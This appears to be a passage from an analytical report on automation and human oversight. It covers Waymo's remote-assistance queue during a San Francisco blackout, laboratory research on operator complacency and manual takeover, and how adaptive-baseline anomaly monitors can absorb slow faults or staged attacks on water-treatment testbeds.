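These assumptions make the limit a poor guide to a blackout. The limit concerns long-run averages, and an outage lasts hours. Suppose the fleet in the made-up example needs 70 answers a minute during outages, which take up 1 per cent of the time, and 40 a minute otherwise. The average is 40.3 a minute, well within the capacity of 60, yet the queue grows by ten a minute during every outage. To avoid this, an operator would need to compare capacity with demand in the worst plausible hours. The assumption of independent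 risk scores also fails when a whole district loses power, although the model's changing reliability states can represent part of that effect.

The model also shows that the threshold should rise as the queue gets longer, so that people receive only the riskiest tasks, which Wang and Rachev call congestion shedding. It should fall when the software becomes less reliable, provided that the immediate increase in risk outweighs the harm from the extra congestion. A blackout gives reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, since the agents have less time and the junctions are harder to judge. Using the model to balance these effects requires numerical values for the harm from a wrong crossing and from a minute of blocked traffic.

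### Poor management or a novel event

Waymo presents the 20 December outage as a "novel challenge" that a cautious design handled fairly well. The outage was severe enough that the city advised residents to stay at home. The confirmation rule had worked during smaller outages, and most vehicles crossed most dark signals.

In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, calls the episode an "operational management failure". He accepts that automated systems often stop and request help when they are uncertain, but he criticises how Waymo handled many vehicles that needed help at the same time.

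The timeline mostly supports Koopman. Signals had been dark for about five hours when the requests surged, and Waymo's facilities had lost power two hours before the surge. The company then took another 55 minutes to suspend service. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which it could have built before the outage. Waymo also acknowledges that its confirmation rules dated from early deployment, and says it is now refining them "to match our current scale". An operator can ask what happens if many of its vehicles meet dark signals at once, even if it can't foresee a particular substation fire.

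The hotline had also failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. This earlier failure makes it harder to blame the unanswered calls in December on the size of the outage alone. The city adds that power failures and earthquakes are bound to happen in San Francisco, even if a company calls them "edge cases".

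Koopman's label understates the part played by the vehicle's design. Managers could have suspended the service sooner or assigned more agents, but the design made each vehicle wait for an answer, however long it took. This rule was cautious when one vehicle got a quick answer, but when hundreds waited for slow ones, it moved the risk from the junction to everyone who needed the road, including a patient waiting for an ambulance. In van Paassen and colleagues' terms, this was a design-induced failure.

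### What the fixes give up

Waymo's main change is to send information about outages to the whole fleet. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context and means they send fewer requests about dark signals there. Waymo says this lets them navigate "more decisively".

This removes a human check from some crossings where the vehicle would previously have requested one. A signal that appears unlit in a district without power is probably off. But the outage information may be wrong at the edge of the outage, or out of date where power has just returned. If the signal is in fact working, a driver on the other road who has a green light will not stop. Even a correct blackout report does not show whether a police officer is directing traffic, as officers were at some junctions that day. The vehicle still has to recognise these cases with its own sensors.

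How much safety is lost by dropping the checks depends on how often agents used to tell a vehicle to stay where it was, which Waymo has not published. If agents approved almost every request, the checks mostly caused delay, and dropping them reduces safety very little. Agents can also make mistakes. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies about remote assistance, and all of them claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office notes that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on that claim.

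However, Waymo has replaced many separate judgements with one shared piece of information. This is efficient when the information is correct, but it creates another common cause of error, since a wrongly marked region could mislead every vehicle in it, while a bad answer from an agent affects only one. Marking a region still seems safer than raising the threshold whenever the queue is long, because it relaxes the check only for the question that the blackout helps to answer. A vehicle unsure about a pedestrian could still ask for help.

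The new internal alert does not make vehicles less cautious at any crossing, but it may sometimes lead Waymo to withdraw them unnecessarily, leaving people without rides during an emergency. A surge in requests triggers the alert, so it would also have come late on 20 December unless smaller increases earlier in the afternoon had been enough to set it off. An alert based on the number of dark signals could have given hours of warning, but with more false alarms.

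Suspending rides earlier would not have cleared the streets immediately. Vehicles heading to a depot or parking place still have to cross junctions, and the city received most of its reports in the two hours after the suspension. An operator that expects a long outage could park its vehicles nearby while its agents still have time to help.

At the March hearing, Waymo also described more training for its hotline staff and a triage system that ranks operational problems by priority. Triage helps an ambulance crew only if the company knows the crew is blocked. Vehicles ranked lower will wait longer, and one of them may be blocking someone.

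Hiring more agents would reduce waiting without removing any checks, but it would cost money, and most of the extra staff would have little to do on a normal day. The company declined to tell the city's supervisors when it would increase its capacity or how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet.

### The regulators' response

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether automated vehicles may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates companies that carry passengers in these vehicles.

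The commission opened a review of its robotaxi rules in August 2025 and added questions about the blackout in January 2026. Stoddard at first claimed that even the number of stopped vehicles was confidential. Three weeks later, Waymo released the number but maintained that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in that review.

San Francisco went much further, asking regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, are updated as the fleet grows, and are tested in joint exercises. It also wants data on the number, duration and location of stops so that it can judge whether a plan is adequate. The request reflects how queues work, since a staffing level that suits one fleet can fail for a slightly larger one.

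A 2026 California bill, SB 1246, would set deadlines for moving a commercial automated vehicle that obstructs traffic. According to an analysis for the state legislature, the limits would be five minutes after detection if the vehicle can drive and 30 minutes if it needs a field crew or a tow. A company could meet the first deadline by employing more agents or by programming its vehicles to send fewer requests for help, so the rule could reduce caution at junctions unless regulators also monitor how the vehicles cross them.

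Matthew Baker, the commissioner in charge of the review, published a proposed decision, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), on 4 September 2026. It covers airports, vehicles built without driver's controls, exemptions from existing rules, permit reinstatement and changes to operating areas. It has no section on stoppages or emergency planning. The commission could vote on it on 8 October at the earliest. The review will stay open after the vote, and a decision on unaccompanied minors is due next.

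In April, the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted its own regulations expanding safety and oversight requirements for all automated vehicles, according to *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (Insurance Journal, 2026). In August, the commission approved Waymo's plans to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). A future power cut or earthquake could therefore affect many more vehicles at once.

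## Experiments on operators who work with adaptive automation

When the X-15's controller and Waymo's vehicles reached their limits, people had to step in at short notice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators. Operators then have to intervene rarely but in difficult situations, while the machine does the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

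Most of her examples come from process plants, such as chemical works, where the operator's job had changed from controlling the process to watching a computer control it. A skilled operator brings the process smoothly to its new level with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing around the target, much as the X-15 did when its gain was too high. The ability to judge the size and timing of a correction fades without use, so a former expert who has to take over may control the process like a novice. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, since something has probably gone wrong with the process.

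A person taking over also needs to know what the process has been doing. According to Bainbridge, operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time for that in an emergency. She doubted that people could prepare by watching the automation closely, because research on vigilance had found that even motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the automation instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

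Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. The first remedy resembles adaptive automation triggered by a schedule. Her paper presents an argument and no experiment, but others have tested its predictions, starting with how well people watch a machine that usually works.

### Watching automation that usually works

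In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation on a PC. The participants did a steering task and managed the fuel by hand, while software detected and corrected instrument malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction that the software missed. For some participants, the software always caught the same proportion of malfunctions. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching malfunctions that the software missed.

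*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier technical report, details the method used with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. The automation caught 14 of them when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low. Over the first 100 minutes, this left each participant 20 malfunctions to catch if reliability stayed high, 70 if it stayed low and 45 if it alternated. A green "OK" light stayed on when the automation missed a malfunction, so participants could detect it only from the pointer on the gauge. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

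The alternating group caught more than 80 per cent of the misses after the fourth block, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The constant group improved once the automation was off but did not match the alternating group. Both groups did equally well at steering and fuel management, so the alternating group had not monitored better by neglecting its other tasks.

Limited attention, the researchers' instruction to focus on the other two tasks, and software that dealt with most malfunctions could justify poor monitoring only among participants with the high-reliability software. When the software missed 7 of 16 malfunctions, checking the gauges was clearly worthwhile, yet these participants monitored no better than those whose software missed 2. The report's explanation is that people form a fixed view of a device early on and keep it as long as the device behaves consistently.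 Varying reliability prevents them from settling on such a view.

In the 1993 paper, however, people caught the misses very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the reliability varied. So "complacency" in these experiments depended on people having other work to do at the same time. This is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although malfunctions are much more frequent in a laboratory session than in a well-run plant, where a person may watch for months without seeing one.

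Competing tasks also appear to disrupt monitoring on real flights. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, cites an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the most common error of situation awareness, usually because of distraction by another task. Some people may also be more prone to distraction. In a study of 40 undergraduates, those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at both monitoring the automation and manual tracking. Questionnaire scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs, so the questionnaire may partly measure general inattention.

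### A period of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested something like Bainbridge's remedy in 1996. As O'Hara and Higgins describe the experiment, people who were not professional pilots did tracking and fuel management in a flight simulation while automation watched the engine instruments. One group took over the engine task at scheduled times. A second group followed the same schedule, but the task went back to the automation only if their manual performance fell short of a set standard. A third group never did the engine task by hand. After a period of manual monitoring, people's detection of automation failures improved by about 66 per cent. If that is a relative gain, someone who had caught 30 of every 100 failures would now catch about 50.

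The result supports Bainbridge but is limited evidence about adaptive automation, because in both groups the manual period began on a schedule, regardless of the participant's workload or attention. The experiment shows the value of taking a turn at the task manually, which a fixed rota could provide without sensors or software to choose the moment.

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews older experiments with conflicting results on whether manual control helps people detect failures. Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft in zero visibility, with the autopilot controlling both axes of flight, one or neither. The pilots missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens found the opposite over several years of experiments with a simpler tracking task. People who were steering detected failures faster and more accurately than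 people who were watching.

William Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be right. In his explanation, steering helps if the controls give the operator direct clues about a failure and the workload is low enough for the operator to notice them. Otherwise, steering only uses up attention. This fits the results, since landing an aircraft blind is more demanding than following a dot, but Rouse proposed it after seeing them. If he is right, a manual period during a busy phase of work could make an operator less likely to spot a fault.

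Switching a task between manual and automated control does not always harm performance. In another experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had participants do three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then all by hand again, and repeated the cycle four times. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, though the benefit shrank with practice, and returning to manual control did no lasting harm. However, only six people had each task automated, so the experiment could have missed a modest decline, and ten minutes of automation was too short for a skill to fade.

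Diagnosis seems to benefit from practice. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems. Some used an aid that made them enter values from the affected subsystems before it gave advice, and others used one that diagnosed the problem by itself. Both aids gave the same advice, but the students with the fully automatic one took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed both aids, the students who had been entering values worked through problems in a more structured way.

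### Taking over after the automation fails

After detecting a failure, the operator has to do the automation's job. Lorenz and colleagues studied this in 2001 with students who ran a simulated environmental control system with a fault-management aid. At its lowest level of automation, the aid guided the student's search for the fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. At the highest level, it also carried out those actions unless the student objected within 45 seconds. The aid gave no help in 10 per cent of trials. According to O'Hara and Higgins, students accustomed to the two higher levels did worse in these trials, partly because they had changed how they gathered information, while those accustomed to the lowest level performed more consistently.

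A 2002 paper by Lorenz and others found a different result, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). People took over better from an aid that acted by itself unless vetoed than from one that only recommended actions. Those who had the veto had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. But the veto had a fixed time limit, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and there were also strong practice effects. Either might explain the result. The time limit could also have prompted people to check, in which case the benefit came from the deadline and not from the higher degree of automation.

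Manzey and others ran a similar comparison in 2008, using a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Student participants worked with no aid, with a diagnosis only, with a diagnosis and recommended actions, or with an aid that carried out the actions once the student approved. All three aids improved performance. But students followed wrong diagnoses about half the time with each of the three aids. There was also some evidence that students with the most automated aid had lost some of their skill in manual control.

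The 2012 paper reports two experiments. The first used 56 engineering students and the same four conditions. To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on a tank, flow meter or history graph, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore tell whether a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis had looked at the evidence against it. Again, only the most automated aid made it harder to return to manual control, but over-reliance on the diagnosis occurred with all three aids.

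In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that people followed bad advice in different ways. Some did not check all the relevant readings. Others saw a contradiction but trusted the aid anyway, and others opened the right readings without taking in what they showed. An accident investigator relying on computer logs could wrongly conclude that this last group had checked properly. The experiment also found that one failure of the aid affected people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. Deliberately giving trainees a wrong diagnosis may therefore be an easy way to make them check.

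### The routine-failure trade-off

Christopher Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of such experiments in 2010, which Onnasch and colleagues extended to 18 studies in 2014. They found that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. With less to do, the operator turns to other things and loses situation awareness of the automated task. When the automation fails, the operator has to rebuild that awareness, decide what to do and act, all at once.

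The losses are small up to a certain degree of automation and become serious beyond it. Onnasch and colleagues placed this boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. The first Manzey experiment fits this only partly, because its participants had trouble taking over only from the aid that also carried out the actions.

Wickens recommended that designers weigh the trade-off against how often the automation is likely to fail. Suppose a higher degree of automation gains *b* on each routine task and loses *c* on each failure, and the automation fails with probability *p*. The higher degree is better on average if

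(1 − p)b > pc.

If the automation saves ten seconds on each task and fails once in 1,000 tasks, it saves 9,990 seconds between failures, so it is worthwhile even if each failure takes the operator an extra two hours. This is less reassuring if a failure can kill people. The calculation also treats *c* as fixed, but operators tend to monitor automation less as it becomes more reliable. Making failures rarer can therefore make each one more harmful, and a designer who measured *c* with an unreliable prototype would underestimate it for a more reliable system.

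Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the trade-off applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that they did not find it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulation. The results may differ because a control room has a crew, written procedures and people trained for failures, while a student in an experiment usually works alone after brief instruction.

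Wickens, Onnasch and others replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). "DOA" is the degree of automation, and "lumberjack effect" is their nickname for the trade-off, since a taller tree falls harder. As the title suggests, they did not consider the study a proper test. A null result is hard to interpret here because, if more automation does not make routine work easier, operators have no spare attention to move elsewhere, and the proposed cause of the later loss is missing.

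Some evidence from professionals supports the trade-off. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots who encountered ice on the wing or tailplane in flight. One aid identified where the ice was, and a more automated one also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel that the aircraft's behavior contradicted the advice. The more automated aid did more harm. However, these pilots were following bad advice, not taking over from automation that had stopped. The trade-off seems well supported for simple tasks done by one person, but its size in a trained crew remains uncertain.

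### Help at the wrong moment

Adaptive automation needs good timing to avoid this trade-off. Sebok and colleagues tested the effect of timing in 2003 by having students do a tracking task. One group got help whenever electrical activity in the brain indicated a rising workload. Each student in a second group got help at the same times as a student in the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third group got help at random times. The first group tracked better and reported less workload than the other two. The second group got as much help as the first, so the difference between them must have come from when the help came.

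Few experiments can show that adaptive automation works better than fixed automation. In an experiment by Wilson and Russell, adaptive help improved performance by 50 per cent compared with no help in a task with four simulated drones. O'Hara and Higgins point out that fixed automation might have done just as well.

Switching automation on or off can itself interrupt what a person is doing. In an experiment with the video game Tetris, an aid showed where the falling block would land. Switching the aid on or off disrupted the players, who had to rotate the block in their heads. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found in 2011 that shifts in automation harmed students' performance in a simulated reconnaissance mission when the task load was high. This is a problem for adaptive automation because it is supposed to switch on when the load is high.

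Adaptive automation can also help with the wrong part of the job. Taylor and colleagues had students drive a simulated ground vehicle while looking for threats and watching a map for changes. Automation that matched the task's demands worked better than fixed automation. Mismatched automation was much less effective and sometimes increased the workload. A driver struggling to spot threats gains little from help with the map and must also keep track of what the automation is doing.

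Another danger is that the automation may repeatedly take over a task and return it. Suppose it takes over when a workload index exceeds 70 and returns the task when the index falls below 70. An operator at 80 gets help, which lowers the index to 60, so the automation returns the task and the index goes back to 80. This cycle would continue even if the demands of the job stayed constant. With a lower threshold for returning the task, say 50, the operator would keep the help. The X-15's engineers used two thresholds in this way for its rockets. Taylor and colleagues recommend a short delay before each switch, so that the system does not react to brief strain. O'Hara and Higgins found little research on where to set such thresholds, and none that showed how long each division of work should last.

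Operators who don't notice that the automation has handed a task back to them may wait for it to do that task. Letting operators control these changes reduces such surprises. In a 2012 study by Kidwell and colleagues, students who supervised several simulated vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level of automation than when their performance triggered the change, but they also had more work to do.

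### Mixed findings on workload

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves performance, but they found no consistent effect on workload. The effect depends largely on the comparison, since adaptive automation is likely to mean less work than doing everything by hand and more than fixed automation, which never returns a task to the operator. But in one study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles, workload was lower with adaptive than with fixed automation, and in another, with a simulated ground vehicle, adaptive automation made no significant difference to workload.

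There was much less evidence on failures. O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment, the 1996 study of engine monitoring, that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people manage automation failures. Their review only tentatively supports the conclusion that it does, which is hardly enough for a regulator to approve a control room.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, a conference paper, pools 35 studies published since 2000. It gives effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The estimates are approximate:

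| Outcome | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and failure management | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an effect of 0.30 means a random person with adaptive automation would do better than a random person without it about 58 per cent of the time. At the bottom of the interval, 0.05, this would be 51 per cent, which is hardly better than chance. The safety category is also broad. It combines measures such as situation awareness and how well people respond to failures, because accidents are too rare to count in a laboratory.

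Johnson's workload result looks clearer than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, but it does not settle the question the review raised, because the comparison groups include both manual work and fixed automation, and a pooled average can hide opposite effects. The paper also compares triggers. Triggers based on the operator's state had the largest benefits, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and in some experiments they increased fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because people felt that the machine was correcting them.

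### Alarm floods

In a plant emergency, the shift from automatic to manual control may coincide with a burst of alarms. ISA-18.2, an industry standard for alarm systems in process plants, defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can effectively manage them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. An operator who needs a minute to understand and respond to each alarm can just keep up with ten in ten minutes.

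On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in equipment upstream. About five hours after the first disturbance, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. If they shared the alarms equally, each had less than five seconds per alarm and received them at more than twelve times the rate in the standard's example.

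Too many of the refinery's alarms arrived at once, as the robotaxis' requests did in San Francisco. The alarms were not adaptive, and most of them may have been correct individually. The investigators also criticised how the alarms were prioritised and the lack of a display showing an overview of the process. Without an overview, operators have to infer the cause from the alarms themselves, and they can't do that while acknowledging an alarm every few seconds.

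Bainbridge warned in 1983 that too many flashing lights would confuse operators, and she recommended software to analyse alarms. Such software could group alarms with a common cause and show the most important first. But if it wrongly treats an alarm as a consequence of another fault, it may hide a separate problem without operators knowing.

### Students and short simulations

Most of the experiments used students with little training, on simulations far simpler than a control room or cockpit. Professionals may do better. Gawron cites experiments in which participants caught 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine by hand and less than 40 per cent when automation did it. Pilots caught more, but still less than 60 per cent. Training seems to reduce the problem without removing it, though this is a single comparison in a simulator and doesn't show how well a crew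 would do if its members checked one another.

An experiment that lasts a few hours cannot test Bainbridge's central claim, that operators' skills decay over years of watching automation. Johnson found no study of long-term skill retention with adaptive automation, but two studies had people work by hand after using automation. One found no difference between those who had used adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. A short experiment also cannot test Bainbridge's other worry, that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

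Laboratory automation also fails much more often than real equipment. The software in the complacency experiments missed between an eighth and almost half of all malfunctions, and the aid in the Lorenz experiment failed in a tenth of trials. Real operators may go years without a serious failure, which gives them less reason to check, so the experiments may understate how badly operators monitor. But students risk nothing by missing a malfunction on a screen, so they may monitor less carefully than operators would. Nobody knows how far these two differences cancel out.

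Finally, most of the failures in these experiments were sudden. O'Hara and Higgins note that the studies did not examine automation that loses its abilities gradually, which may be harder to detect. Older autopilot tests suggest their concern is justified. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot simply stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered slowly off course. The slow drift at least produced a movement the pilots could see. Automation that compensates for a growing fault, like the engine computer with the cracked hose, may remove even that clue.

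## Monitoring software that learns a slow fault as normal

Software that checks a gauge every second for years can detect gradual faults that operators miss. If it compares each reading with a fixed baseline, it will detect any drift that goes far enough. But many monitors update their baseline as they run, so they can adjust to a slow fault and treat it as normal.

There are other reasons to update the model besides wear and the seasons. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that track physical systems through live data, lists new process settings, varying materials and degrading sensors. The last is a problem because a degrading sensor is also a fault that the monitor ought to report.

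A monitor with a fixed baseline can raise too many false alarms to be useful. In *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2025), monitors with fixed baselines correctly classified only about half of a robot's normal readings. Updating the baseline raised the figure to 99.4 per cent, and the monitor still detected every anomaly. However, these anomalies came and went during the test, so the baseline had little time to absorb them.

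### How a moving baseline hides a drift

Suppose a monitor moves its baseline a fraction λ of the way to each new reading. If x_t is reading number t and b_t is the baseline after that reading, then

b_t = b_{t−1} + λ(x_t − b_{t−1}).

The monitor raises an alarm when the gap between the reading and the previous baseline, g_t = x_t − b_{t−1}, exceeds a limit k.

Now a fault makes the reading drift upwards by r per sample. Each update closes a fraction λ of the gap, and the next reading widens it by r:

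g_{t+1} = (1 − λ)g_t + r.

The gap stops growing when the part that closes, λg, equals r. It therefore settles at r/λ. If the baseline was correct when the drift began, the gap after t samples is

g_t = (r/λ)(1 − (1 − λ)^t),

which approaches r/λ from below. The drift alone never triggers the alarm if r is less than kλ, however long it lasts.

Take λ = 0.01, r = 0.02 and k = 3, with readings measured in standard deviations of their normal variation. The gap settles at 2:

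| Samples since the fault began | True drift | Gap from the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.0 |

A monitor with a fixed baseline would raise an alarm after about 150 samples. One with a moving baseline still has not raised an alarm after 1,000, when the reading is 20 standard deviations from where it started.

A faster drift does trigger the alarm, but late. At r = 0.04, the gap rises toward 4 and crosses the limit of 3 after 138 samples, compared with 75 for a fixed baseline. A sudden fault triggers the alarm at once, but if the reading jumps by 5 and stays there, the gap falls below 3 after about 50 samples and the alarm clears with the fault still present.

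A smaller λ would make the monitor more sensitive to slow faults, but also to harmless drift, because the same formula applies to both. If a change of season moves the reading by 0.02 per sample, λ must be above about 0.0067 to keep the gap below 3. The monitor will then also miss any fault that moves the reading at that rate or more slowly. No value of λ can separate a fault from a seasonal change that moves the reading at the same rate.

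### What noise changes

Noise in real readings makes the hidden drift easier to see. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a healthy machine produces a reading more than 3 above the baseline about once in 740 samples. Once the drift has raised the average reading to 2 above the baseline, the noise has to add only 1 to reach the limit of 3, and about one reading in six crosses it.

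But many monitors ignore isolated crossings because they are usually noise. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents help to run a chemical plant, confirms a fault only when a statistic exceeds its threshold for three consecutive samples. Under that rule, and with independent noise, the settled gap of 2 would raise an alarm about once in 300 samples, which an operator might well dismiss as a glitch. A drift of 0.005 per sample would leave a gap of 0.5 and raise an alarm about once in four million samples, even though the reading would be off by 5 standard deviations after the first thousand.

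A lower limit detects faults sooner but gives more false alarms, a trade-off that *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) formalizes. In the example, lowering k from 3 to 2 reduces the largest drift that can go undetected from 0.03 to 0.02 per sample, but raises the false-alarm rate for single readings from one in 740 to one in 44.

### Baselines for many sensors

A plant may have dozens of sensors whose readings rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations in which normal readings vary most, and the monitor then checks each new set of readings against them. *OperAItor* uses the standard calculation. If z is the row of scaled readings, P contains the main combinations and Λ contains the normal variance of each, then

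t = zP and T² = tΛ⁻¹tᵀ.

T² is large when the plant has moved unusually far in a direction in which it normally varies. A second statistic, Q, measures the part of z that the main combinations cannot reproduce, so it is large when sensors that normally move together stop doing so.

The *OperAItor* monitor learns from 3,040 samples of simulated normal operation, or about 25 hours. Its 42 inputs include the controllers' outputs, so it can detect a controller compensating more to hold the process on target. The petrol engine's cracked hose would show up in the same way, because the growing fuel correction is a controller output.

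Recursive PCA, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2000, keeps the model up to date. *A recursive subspace based method for errors-in-variables model identification of time-varying systems* (2026) describes how it works. Each new batch of readings changes the covariance matrix, which records how the sensors vary together, and a forgetting factor μ determines how much weight the old data keep. The software then recalculates the main combinations. In the simplest form, with one reading at a time, the update is

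S_t = μS_{t−1} + (1 − μ)zᵀz,

so 1 − μ does the job of λ.

The drift can also hide the fault by increasing the variance that the model learns as normal, even if the average stays fixed. A deviation of 4 adds 16 to T² in a direction whose learned variance is 1, but only 4 if the drift has raised that variance to 4.

### Experiments on absorbed faults

The clearest example of absorption comes from a staged ten-hour attack on SWaT, a water treatment testbed. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared three baselines using the outputs of five existing detectors. The fixed baseline came from normal training data. The software refitted the rolling baseline every hour, using a 12-hour window that had ended an hour earlier. The guarded baseline worked the same way, except that the software skipped a refit if more than 20 per cent of the last hour's readings had exceeded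 a recent alarm limit.

The first three results columns give the probability that a random moment during an attack scores higher than a random normal moment, where 0.5 is chance. Each of the last two gives the percentage of attack readings caught and, after the slash, the percentage of normal readings falsely flagged.

| Detector | Fixed | Rolling | Guarded | Alarms, fixed | Alarms, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
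| GDN | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.802 | 93.3 / 79.6 | 35.1 / 1.3 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 0.709 | 0.920 | 94.6 / 79.2 | 71.2 / 1.4 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 0.391 | 0.391 | 93.4 / 78.3 | 7.1 / 2.1 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.834 | 94.1 / 80.3 | 40.2 / 4.7 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 68.8 / 1.3 | 5.2 / 1.2 |

With the fixed baseline, four of the five detectors flagged about 80 per cent of normal readings, although their threshold flagged only 1 per cent of the training data. They caught nearly every attack reading because they flagged most normal readings too. Updating the baseline removed most of the false alarms but made these detectors miss many attack readings. The fixed baseline of the fifth detector, GeCo, still suited the plant, and updating it cut the share of attack readings GeCo caught from 68.8 to 5.2 per cent with hardly any change in false alarms.

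Another comparison suggests that the long attack was the cause. Shi and colleagues kept the baseline fixed but ranked each score against those in a similar 12-hour window. This lowered the probability in the table by about 0.2 for GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD. The drop disappeared when they left the longest attack out of the evaluation. By the end of that attack, most of the window was attack data, so an attack reading no longer looked unusual.

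Updating worked much better on WADI, a water distribution testbed. Three detectors had baselines that no longer fitted, and guarded updates improved their scores by 0.20 to 0.34. Averaged over all 15 combinations of detector and testbed, never updating scored 0.751 and always updating scored 0.759. Updating only where the readings had stayed far from the baseline for most of the recording scored 0.809. But this policy needs the complete recording, so an operator could not have used it live. It could also update on a long-lasting fault, since that can keep readings far from the baseline too.

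An attack usually starts abruptly, whereas a bearing wears gradually. Shi and colleagues also tested the selective policy on process faults in a small batch distillation plant, using much shorter windows. The policy recommended updates for 17 recordings. Results improved on 5, got worse on 8 and hardly changed on 4. The researchers concluded that the policy had not transferred reliably.

*TARD* (2025) includes a case closer to a slow fault, a blockage that developed gradually at the inlet of a separator in an industrial-scale flow facility at Cranfield. A detector that adapted too little to the changing conditions raised the alarm late. Another adapted too closely to the few samples from the new conditions and missed some faulty readings. The paper's adaptive method did better than either, which suggests that adaptation can help with slow faults if it is selective enough.

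Slow faults are hard to detect even when the monitor's baseline is fixed. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) simulated an air-conditioning system whose temperature sensor drifted by 2.5 °C over two days. An ordinary PCA monitor flagged only 111 of 1,032 faulty samples, and its fault score did not stay above the threshold until about the 900th. A version that combined several PCA models with knowledge of the system found the drift on the first day.

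Windows of past data also delay detection of sudden faults, because just after a fault begins, most of the window still holds earlier data. *Interpretable Fault Detection using Projections of Mutual Information Matrix* (2020) compared several methods with 100-sample windows on the Tennessee Eastman process, a common test case that simulates a chemical plant. On one fault, the paper's own method raised an alarm after 8 samples and an older method after 24. A third method raised a false alarm 18 samples before the fault began. None of the methods used adaptive baselines, so these delays come from the windows alone.

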